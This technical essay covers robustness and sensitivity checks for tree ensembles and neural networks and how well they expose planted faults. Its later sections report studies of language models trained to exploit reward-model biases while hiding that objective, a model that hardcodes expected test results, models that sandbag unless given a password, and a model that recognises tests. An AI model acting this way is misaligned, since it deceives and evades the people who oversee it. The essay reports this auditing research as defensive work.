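A tree ensemble's output is constant between split thresholds and jumps at them, so neither PGD nor Lipschitz bounds work on it. PGD fails because the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. No finite Lipschitz constant exists, because the output can jump by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

Suppose a fraud model looks only at the amount of a payment, x, and flags positive scores:

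score = −0.5 + I(x > 50.0) − I(x > 50.1)

The indicator I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each of these terms is a tree with a single split. The score is 0.5 for payments above 50.0 and up to 50.1, and −0.5 for all others, so the decision flips only inside an interval 0.1 wide.

An analyst who tests a payment of 49.9 with random changes of up to 5 in either direction samples from a range 10 wide. Each sample has a 1 percent chance of landing in the interval, so the probability that 100 samples all miss it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. If the flip required two variables to land in intervals this narrow at once, 100 samples would all miss it 99 percent of the time.

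The jumps also make an exact answer possible. The output changes only at thresholds, so one run in each interval is enough, and the example needs just three. But the number of combinations of intervals grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables with ten thresholds each divide the input space into 11<sup>20</sup> regions, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, so a practical method has to rule out most regions without running the model in them.

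### Exact verification

The worst-case perturbation is easy to find for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the analyst checks the leaves whose boxes contain an allowed perturbed input. In an ensemble, the score depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree, and many combinations of leaves are impossible because their boxes do not overlap.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, express the search for the smallest change that flips a decision as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records whether each split condition is true. Another records which leaf is active in each tree, with constraints that make exactly one leaf active and keep it consistent with the splits above it. The score is then the sum of the active leaves' values,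 and general-purpose software can run the search.

In the example, let p₁ be 1 if x ≤ 50.0 and p₂ be 1 if x ≤ 50.1. Any payment that meets the first condition also meets the second, so p₁ ≤ p₂. The score becomes:

score = −0.5 + (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = −0.5 + p₂ − p₁

The highest possible value is 0.5, at p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, the interval that random testing often misses. If the analyst allows changes of only 0.05, a payment of 49.9 can't exceed 49.95, so p₁ and p₂ must both be 1. This proves that the decision can't change.

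In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues proposed a geometric method that searches for the possible combination of leaves with the highest total. Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a set of intervals, one for each feature. If every two intervals in a group overlap, all of them share at least one point, and the same is therefore true of boxes. This means a combination of leaves is possible exactly when every two of their boxes overlap. To save time, the method merges trees in small groups and adds up the groups' highest values.

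The sum is an upper bound, but it can be higher than the true maximum. If the two thresholds in the example were swapped, the score would gain 1 above 50.1 and lose 1 above 50.0. Taking each tree's best value separately would give a bound of 0.5. But no payment is both above 50.1 and at most 50.0, so the true maximum would be −0.5. Merging the two trees shows that these leaves don't overlap.

Veritas, the solver from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021), also searches for overlapping leaves. An analyst can stop it early and use the best result it has found. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding the worst-case perturbation is NP-hard for tree ensembles, as it is for ReLU networks.

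### Sensitivity to chosen features

A robustness certificate covers inputs near one record. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) consider all possible inputs. They ask whether any two inputs that differ only in a chosen set of features F receive different decisions. The features in F can change by any amount.

Some flips matter more than others, so the paper adds a margin p. One input must have a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. In its example of a model that recommends television shows, changing one feature moves the raw score from −1.1 to 0.7, while changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9, which takes the model from near certainty of one class to near certainty of the other.

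The problem is NP-complete even if F contains a single feature. Ahmad and colleagues proved this for trees of depth 3, and *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to trees with only one split. The later proof constructs an ensemble that encodes subset sum, the known hard problem of deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target.

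A tree ensemble can encode the puzzle of whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. Three trees each add one of the numbers to the score if the tree's own yes-or-no feature is on. A fourth tree adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the feature under test. The sign of the score determines the decision. When only 3 and 8 are added, the score is −0.5 or 0.5, so the tested feature flips the decision. For any total other than 11, both possible scores have the same sign. Finding out whether the tested feature can ever flip the decision therefore means solving the puzzle, even though each tree is easy to read.

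Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, describes each split and node with true-or-false variables. It rounds the leaf values in the direction that makes a flip easier to find, so a "pass" is reliable. They tested it mostly on boosted models from earlier research, with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour for each feature:

| Data | Trees | Depth | Features | Average time per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
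| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 11 | 2.8 seconds |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 seconds |
| RNA sequences | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 seconds |
| Synthetic | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16.5 seconds |
| ijcnn1, a standard benchmark | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 seconds, with timeouts |
| Particle physics | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 seconds, with timeouts |

The number of trees is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to check. The synthetic model has more than three times as many trees as the ijcnn1 model, but SensPB checked it about 20 times as fast, perhaps because the synthetic model's trees are shallower. Veritas was as fast as SensPB on the smallest models but took 346 seconds on the RNA model, and it found no solution within an hour on the largest ones. Veritas was not designed for this question, so the comparison doesn't show how it performs on ordinary robustness problems.

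The question is closely related to individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. If F contains only an applicant's sex, a counterexample is a pair of applicants whose records differ only in sex and only one of whom gets the loan. A pass proves that no such pair exists among all possible applicants, which testing on past customers cannot do.

But a model that never uses the applicant's sex passes automatically, even if it penalizes jobs that mostly women do. Devos and colleagues include such proxy variables in their version of the question, although the analyst has to know which ones are proxies. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of fairness is one of many competing ones. For a feature such as income, the lender usually wants a change to flip the decision.

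Every feature could flip the decision in the RNA and ijcnn1 models, as could all ten features tested in the particle physics model. Knowing whether a feature can flip the decision therefore does little to separate good models from bad ones. A counterexample might also describe an applicant who could never exist.

### Finding realistic counterexamples

Varshney and colleagues illustrate this last problem with a model that classifies handwritten digits. In one pair of images, the model's answer changes from 3 to 8, but both images are meaningless blobs. In a more useful pair, both images look like a 3, but changing 20 pixels makes the model classify the second as an 8.

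The tool SViM searches for realistic pairs of inputs in two ways. It gives higher scores to values that are common in the data, multiplying the share of records in each feature's interval. This treats the features as independent, so a combination such as a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies could still score well. SViM therefore also excludes combinations of feature ranges that contain no data, such as patients under 25 with more than six pregnancies. Using both methods reduced the average distance between the counterexamples and the nearest data from 0.57 to 0.17.

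SViM uses the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with two copies of the variables, one for each input. If none of the splits above a leaf involve the features in F, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. The leaf's value then cancels out of the difference between the two scores, so the solver can leave it out of that calculation. On 1,290 problems with a one-hour limit, SViM never timed out, while SensPB did so 205 times and the original program 153 times. The largest models had 800 trees and used German credit records, so exact answers to this question are feasible for some ensembles of the size a bank might use.

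### Glitches

A small change in the input can reasonably flip a model's decision. If a university accepts students above a certain grade, two students with nearly equal grades can get different decisions. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for flips that are harder to justify, such as when a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical student with 8.65.

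They define a glitch using three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle. The output at x must be higher than both of the others or lower than both, and the jumps must be large for the distance:

min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α

The magnitude of a glitch is the largest α that satisfies this condition. In the payment example, the three points can be 50.0, 50.05 and a value just above 50.1. The score jumps by 1 each way over a distance of slightly more than 0.1, so the magnitude is just under 10.

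To compare glitches with ordinary instability, Chandra and colleagues examined inputs near 2,200 test records in an ijcnn1 model. Small changes flipped the decision for 258 of the records. In 35 of these cases, nearby training records had different labels, so a flip was expected. In 137, the nearby training records all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were no nearby pairs to compare. On a diabetes model, 389 of 392 flips were of the expected kind, so counting every flip as a fault would greatly overstate that model's problems.

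Local searches usually found far fewer glitches than flips, at 34 for the ijcnn1 model and 23 for the diabetes one. But rarity alone doesn't make glitches better evidence of a fault. The paper's most direct support comes from a breast cancer model and a feature called mean concave points, which measures dents in the outlines of cells:

| Mean concave points | Predicted probability of cancer |
|---|---|
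| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. However, the record also includes a standard error of −0.6 for the cells' radius, and a standard error can't be negative, so no patient could have exactly this record. A real patient might still get the same three predictions, because a tree's prediction depends only on which side of each threshold a value falls. Finding such a patient would require a search that takes the data into account, like SViM's.

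Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, uses a mixed-integer program with three copies of the variables. They ran it on 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees and found at least one glitch in each. In a bankruptcy model with 200 trees, Vikriti found one in 7.5 seconds, and separate searches found glitches in all 16 features. Finding the largest glitch is much harder, and the search for it on this model ran out of time after 5,000 seconds.

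These searches used a low threshold, α = 0.001, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. A decision that flipped and flipped back over a feature's whole range could count as a glitch even if the output moved by only 0.001 each way. Some of the glitches may therefore be broad curves that reflect a real relationship, such as a disease being most common in middle age. A glitch's magnitude is more informative than its existence, and an analyst would still have to examine the large ones individually.

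### Counting the affected regions

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the sensitive regions of the input space instead of looking for a single sensitive pair of inputs. The trees' thresholds divide the space into regions, and the output is constant within each one. A region counts as sensitive if changing only the chosen features, and crossing at most d thresholds, can lead to another region where the output differs by more than a gap G.

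In their example, two features have two thresholds each, which makes nine regions. One feature may change, with d = 1 and G = 80. Two neighbouring regions have outputs of −15 and 70, a difference of 85. No other permitted move changes the output by more than 80, so the count is two of the nine regions.

The tool XCount divides this calculation into smaller problems. Each one fixes the chosen features to a particular pair of settings, which makes many branches unreachable, so the tool can remove them. XCount then represents the difference between the two outputs as a decision diagram and counts the regions where it exceeds G. The same region can appear in several of the smaller problems, so XCount uses random samples to estimate the total without counting it twice. In the experiments, the estimate was guaranteed to be within 10 percent of the true count with a probability of at least 90 percent.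 Where an exact count was available, 99 percent of the estimates were within 10 percent of it.

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. Each problem had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Exact general-purpose counter (Ganak) | 721 |
| Approximate general-purpose counter (ApproxMC) | 579 |
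| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as the next best method but failed on just over half. Its success rate fell below 50 percent for ensembles with more than 400 thresholds. Counting therefore remains limited to smaller models than searching for a single pair.

The paper suggests that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of the input space, and that a bank could use XCount to check this. But the count gives every region the same weight, regardless of its size or how many customers it contains. The payment model at the start of this section has three regions, and each borders one with a different decision. With d = 1 and G = 0.5, all three count as sensitive, although the troublesome interval is only 0.1 wide. A model could also be sensitive in only 1 percent of its regions but have most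 of its customers in them. A limit meant to protect applicants would need to weight each region by the number of people in it.

### Repairing unstable ensembles

A monotonicity constraint forces the output to move in only one direction as a feature rises. For example, a lender might require that more savings never lower an applicant's credit score. Boosting software can enforce the constraint during training by rejecting splits that would violate it.

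Chandra and colleagues point out that a monotonic model can't have glitches, because its output never reverses direction. In the payment example, requiring that the score never fall as the payment grows would exclude the tree that subtracts 1 above 50.1. The jump at 50.0 would remain, so a small change could still flip the decision for a payment of 49.9. The constraint also wouldn't stop an applicant's sex from affecting the outcome.

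Monotonicity makes verification much easier. If a fraud score can only rise with the number of payments and only fall with the age of the account, its highest value over a range of both is at the most payments and the youngest account. A single run of the model then gives the exact worst case, however many trees there are. The same reasoning works for any number of features if the model is monotonic in all of them.

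How much a monotonicity constraint harms a model depends on whether the true relationship is monotonic. Thieves may test a stolen card with a tiny payment before making a large one, so both very small and very large payments can be suspicious. A score that could only rise with the amount could not be higher for tiny payments than for ordinary ones. Chandra and colleagues note that many relationships are monotonic only over part of their range, or not at all, so a bank can't sensibly impose the constraint on every feature.

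Robust training evaluates each possible split as if an attacker could move nearby training records across the threshold. This favours thresholds with few records close to them. This preference can lower accuracy, since the threshold that best separates the two classes may have many records close to it.

Several of the models that Chandra and colleagues tested come in pairs, one with robust training and one without:

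| Data | Features with a glitch, robust model | Features with a glitch, ordinary model | Largest glitch, robust model | Largest glitch, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.018 | 0.070 |
| Diabetes | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| ijcnn1 | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| Web spam | 68 of 76 | 98 of 99 | 0.116 | 0.115 |

Robust training reduced the largest glitch by about three quarters or more in the two medical models but made almost no difference in the other two. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar contrast. Two of the 11 features could flip the decision in the robust breast cancer model, compared with four in the ordinary one, but every feature could flip it in the robustly trained ijcnn1 model. Robust training can leave a model open to such flips because it guards against small changes, while their test lets the chosen feature take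 any value.

Ordinary regularization may help too. Naik and colleagues trained models on census income data with increasing penalties on the leaf values, which discourages unnecessary splits. They used the same regions for all the models, so a model couldn't get a lower count just by having fewer thresholds. The number of sensitive regions fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy stayed at about 86 percent. But the reported precision and recall imply that predicting the larger class for everyone would have been right about 84 percent of the time, so accuracy had little room to fall. The models' ability to rank people, which is a better test here, also hardly changed.

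## Which known faults the checks find and which they miss

Researchers can test the two checks by planting a fault in a model, because they then know what a good check should find. Most of these experiments again use image classifiers and language models rather than models trained on bank records.

### Planted triggers in image classifiers

A trojan is a fault that someone implants in a network so that a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, produces a chosen wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet that classifies ImageNet photographs. Four triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face, pasted onto a photograph. Four were styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. To plant the fork trigger, the researchers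 took training photographs that already contained a fork, relabelled them as cicadas, and trained the network on the altered data. This changed the labels of only about one image in 1,500.

The pasted pictures and the styles produced the planted answer in 82 to 100 percent of cases, and the everyday objects did so in 31 to 43 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the fault.

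The researchers compared nine methods of making pictures that might reveal a trigger. Four were versions of activation maximization. Two of these maximized the output neuron for the planted class, such as cicada. The other two used the ten neurons in the layer before it that most raised the score for that class when the researchers doubled their activations. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options.

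The best method led people to the right answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight options. If everyone who failed to recognize a trigger guessed at random, people recognized it only about 42 percent of the time (0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49). An analyst with a real model would also have no list of options to choose from.

Pictures of the inner neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest this is probably because several neurons together detect a trigger, while many of the pictures show features that have little to do with it. This is a reason not to read much into the three red neurons in Hall and colleagues' drawings. One version of activation maximization, applied to the output neuron, was among the better methods. Most of the other better methods came from research on adversarial examples. These methods search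 for a patch that changes the network's output when pasted into many different photographs, which is closer to sensitivity analysis.

In a separate test, the researchers used images that already contained a pasted trigger to try 16 tools that mark the parts of an image responsible for the answer. Most of the tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how much the output changes, consistently did better. Occlusion is a basic form of sensitivity analysis, so perturbing the input can locate a trigger if the analyst has an image that contains it, but such an image is hard to find.

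Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry in a follow-up contest set a new record on the twelve triggers. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two of the five entries named all four, and both compared the faulty network with a normal one. One of these two measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of concepts and kept those that mattered much more to the faulty network. A bank could use this method only if it had a version of its model that it knew to be sound.

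Another entry, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, found three of the four secret triggers with a modified form of activation maximization. They stopped maximizing the output neuron directly because the resulting pictures emphasized a class's ordinary features and hid subtler ones, such as triggers. The input that activates a neuron most may therefore not reveal a fault that activates it less.

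Neither study found a method that reliably revealed the style triggers. A network with a fork trigger responds consistently on ordinary photographs and is nearly as accurate as before, but is unreliable under new conditions, such as a set of photographs with many forks. Pasting a wide range of everyday objects into the test images could expose the fault, but small changes to each pixel probably wouldn't.

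### A language model with a hidden objective

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of human raters. If the reward model favours some responses for bad reasons, the language model can learn to exploit its errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit such errors and then had teams investigate it.

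*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

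Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Their techniques included examining sparse autoencoder features, probing the model's behaviour and searching its training data. An auditor using features can note which ones are active during an odd response, then read their top-activating examples.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents repeat the audit. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 percent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers had used this audit to develop their agents, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

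It is unclear how much the features themselves contributed to this success. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the features may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data, since a feature's top-activating examples can lead an auditor to the incriminating documents.

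They therefore repeated the audit with an autoencoder trained only on general text. Its features revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them, and did not reliably raise the agents' success rate. A newer tool did raise it reliably. This tool uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, and it trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. Agents with this tool could find the objective without access to the training data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so auditors look for themes that recur.

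Searching the training data was much simpler and also worked well, so an auditor with the right documents may not need to look inside the model. Agents that could search only the earlier training data, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they looked mainly there.

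Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They added up each feature's activation over many prompts and examined the 20 with the highest totals, a form of maximum activation analysis. One feature was active when the model exploited several different biases, such as recommending films and writing pointless decimal places. In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who read only its top-activating examples from that model might have dismissed it. The researchers ran no blind audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the hidden objective.

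A model that follows the supposed preferences of reward models at the user's expense could pass both checks. It may add chocolate to recipe after recipe, even when the request changes slightly. This behavior makes some of its answers incorrect, but an accuracy test will miss the problem if the graders share those preferences. Independent doctors who graded the model's medical advice could find the most harmful errors, though they might not discover what the errors had in common.

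### Audits of many models

Results from a single hidden objective may not apply to others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

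The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, which didn't use the model's internals. In this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued. The same technique without the second model brought no improvement, partly because the agent often didn't use it.

Sparse autoencoder features provided little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with features. Two tools that only varied the input reached 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The features correctly pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions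 about coding and missed the cheating.

The value of tools that read or alter activations also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. In models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points in models that learned from documents and by 3.8 points in models that learned from conversations. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a fault would arise by accident, so an auditor can't assume the tools will help.

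In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for reading or altering activations helped the agent find this, but a tool that had the model write users' messages did, because some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent could then compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. The model's feedback was consistent within each group of users but wrong for Anthropic researchers. A perturbation that changes only the user's stated employer exposes this fault, but an analyst has to think of trying it.

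*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. In one case, the evidence suggested that misleading parameter names had caused the model Gemma to make a coding error.

The researchers then asked other agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents with any of three tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether one led to the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that such tools have not yet clearly helped agents investigate models.

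This favours sensitivity analysis for questions about causes, since running the edit answers them directly. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that analysts often use activation tools when no experiment can answer the question. The tools may also help analysts choose which edits to try.

### Consistent use of a misleading cue

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in its data but doesn't determine it. Suppose a gang used one type of phone for 90 percent of the fraud in a bank's records, and 1 percent of honest payments came from the same type. A network that flagged this phone would catch 90 percent of the fraud in test records from the same period. The gang's payments would activate the same neurons each time, and changing the amounts by a few cents wouldn't change the network's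 output. If the gang then switched to phones as varied as those of other customers, the network would catch only about 1 percent of the gang's fraud.

Casper and colleagues found cues of this kind in an ordinary image network with no trojans. The network tended to label an envelope as a carton when they pasted a cat onto the picture, and a tandem bicycle as a tricycle when they pasted in a young child. They attribute both errors to biases in the training photographs, presumably because those photographs often show cats in cartons and young children on tricycles.

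To see how common such misleading cues were, the researchers ran an automated search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses and selected ten natural pictures for each pair. Of these pictures, 6.9 percent changed the network's answer to the intended class at least half the time. Pieces of real photographs of the intended class reached that level 10.4 percent of the time. The misleading cues worked much less well between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothes for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 pictures reached the same level.

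Reading activations can help find a shortcut. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbal descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred from faint hints that the user's first language was Russian. One such message mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", so that word alone did not explain the reply. The researchers then used the descriptions to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

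A model that relies on a shortcut can be correct on test records from the same source and still be unreliable under new conditions. An analyst who suspects a shortcut can test the model on records where the cue and the outcome don't occur together. In the fraud example, the analyst would change the phone on records of known fraud and add the suspicious phone to honest records. If the fraud scores fall in the first case and rise in the second, the network has learned to recognize the phone instead of the fraud.

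### Too much stability

A model can also ignore changes that should alter its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to this problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the right answer, according to human judges, but not the network's answer. Some of the networks had certificates proving that changes of that size could not alter their decisions. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this opposite error more common.

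A fraud model can have the same problem. Suppose one of its inputs is the distance between the customer's phone and the shop's card terminal. The phone is at the terminal in an honest payment and 2 kilometres away in a payment with a stolen card, and the two records are otherwise identical. The bank scales every input to run from 0 to 1, and a distance of 1,000 kilometres becomes 1, so the records differ by 0.002 in a single input.

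The bank requires the model's decision to stay the same when any input changes by up to 0.01, which is 10 kilometres for the distance input. A verifier certifies that the model approves the honest payment and every record within that limit. The theft is one of those records, so the certificate proves that the model misses it. The model also misses any other theft whose distance differs from the honest payment's by less than 10 kilometres, if the other inputs match.

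The conflict arises with any type of model. If two records with different right answers are a distance d apart, a model that classifies both correctly must have a certified radius below d at each. A Lipschitz bound leads to the same limit. The honest payment and the theft are 0.002 apart, so with a constant of 1 their scores can differ by at most 0.002. If the threshold falls between those scores, both certified radii must be below 0.002.

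Comparing activations wouldn't reveal the problem either. The two records are almost identical, so they are likely to activate the same neurons, which counts in the model's favour under Hall and colleagues' rule. The error also improves standard robustness scores, because these are based on the assumption that the right answer stays the same throughout the allowed range of changes.

The model is stable near the honest payment but wrong about the theft. To find such errors, an analyst can ask fraud investigators for the smallest changes that would alter their judgement, then check whether the model's decision changes too. Some variants in *Humanity's First Exam* test language models this way. The investigators' examples would also show the bank that 10 kilometres is too large a tolerance for this input.

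### Resistance to noise but not to natural change

The noise that analysts add to an image or a payment record may differ from the changes that occur in use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including artificial changes such as noise and natural ones such as newly collected photographs. Robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

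A direct comparison of accuracy could mislead, because models that do better on the original test images usually do better on new photographs too. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

ρ = A<sub>new</sub> − β(A<sub>original</sub>)

A<sub>new</sub> is the model's accuracy on the new images, and β(A<sub>original</sub>) is the accuracy that models with the same score on the original images usually reach on the new ones. For example, suppose models with 76 percent accuracy on the original images usually score 64 percent on new photographs. Training on noisy images might raise a model's accuracy under noise from 40 to 60 percent. If the model still scores 76 percent on the original images and 64 percent on the new ones, its effective robustness is 64 − 64 = 0, so the training has helped with noise but not with new photographs.

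Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues examined did not make models more robust to the natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy. A year later, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. It reduced the gap by up to 75 percent when used without further training on ImageNet. Alex Fang and colleagues concluded in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) that the variety of the training images was the main cause of this improvement.

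These results concern images, but the same gap can appear in a fraud model. A model that is stable under random changes of a few cents to the tested records may still be unreliable when customers adopt a new way to pay. The bank can look for this problem before deployment by training the model on earlier payments and testing it on later ones, or by testing it on another country's payments. Testing on a random sample set aside from the same year would probably miss it.

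### Rare triggers and recognized tests

A model may behave normally until its input contains a rare phrase, which random perturbations and ordinary datasets are unlikely to include. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that hid their abilities unless the input contained a trigger, such as a password. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after further work.

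A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently during the test than in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 that it had recognized a test, including on seven evaluations where its answers never mentioned being tested.

In both situations, the model can be consistent, stable and correct on every tested input but unreliable under new conditions. Monitoring the model in use could expose what the tests missed, though possibly only after the fault has caused harm. The UK AI Security Institute also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment testing found that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

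## How reviewers and regulators use the checks

After the 2017 article, Patrick Hall's published advice moved towards sensitivity analysis and away from maximum activation analysis. In their 2019 booklet, Hall and Gill use 24 tables to describe techniques for examining models and data. One covers sensitivity analysis, but none covers maximum activation analysis. They don't explain why they left it out.

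For neural networks, they recommend methods that use derivatives to divide a prediction into contributions from the input variables. For tree ensembles, they favour Shapley values, which come from game theory and serve the same purpose. These methods suit lenders because US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the reasons for the refusal. A lender can turn the contribution of a missed payment into such a reason, but can't do the same with a neuron's activation.

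Hall and Gill's definition of sensitivity analysis requires "acceptable" outputs, although their entry on trust still requires outputs to remain "stable" when someone subtly corrupts the data. An analyst can measure stability by comparing two outputs, but needs an outside standard to decide what is acceptable. Hall and Gill suggest testing for accuracy, fairness and security as well as stability.

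Consistency isn't enough, because a system can make errors in a consistent pattern. The Gender Shades project tested commercial facial recognition systems and found that they were consistently less accurate for women and people with darker skin.

They also warn that training on the same data can produce many models that are about equally accurate but work differently inside. A bank that retrains its fraud network every few months may therefore find that different neurons respond to fraud each time, even if the scores barely change. The bank would have to repeat any activation analysis for each new version.

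### An explainable model that made many errors

*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) recommends using explanations to understand a model, and debugging and discrimination tests to decide whether to trust it. Debugging includes sensitivity analysis, residual analysis and security audits. Under this division, maximum activation analysis would count as explanation, since it describes how a model works.

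People can trust a model without being able to explain it, or the reverse. Banks used neural networks to detect fraud years before reliable explanation techniques were widely available, and trusted the ones that performed well. Hall, Gill and Schmidt describe a boosted tree ensemble they trained to predict which credit card customers would default as "explainable, but probably not trustworthy". Shapley values showed that the model relied most on the customer's latest repayment status. It often missed defaults by customers whose latest payment was on time, and often wrongly predicted default by customers who had recently paid late.

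Their evidence of over-reliance is a plot of residuals, which were large and positive for many customers who had paid on time and large and negative for many who had paid late. But a good model can produce the same pattern. Suppose 70 percent of late payers default, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7. The residual is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for those who default and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 for those who pay. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the probabilities are right for the group despite the large negative residuals. A second model that used the other variables more and made fewer errors would be stronger evidence of over-reliance.

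The model could easily pass both checks, because late payers would probably share leaves in many trees and changing a bill by a few dollars would probably leave the score unchanged. An analyst could reveal the model's reliance on repayment status by changing that status by one month and seeing the score jump. But the analyst would need the customers' actual repayments to tell whether the jump was too large.

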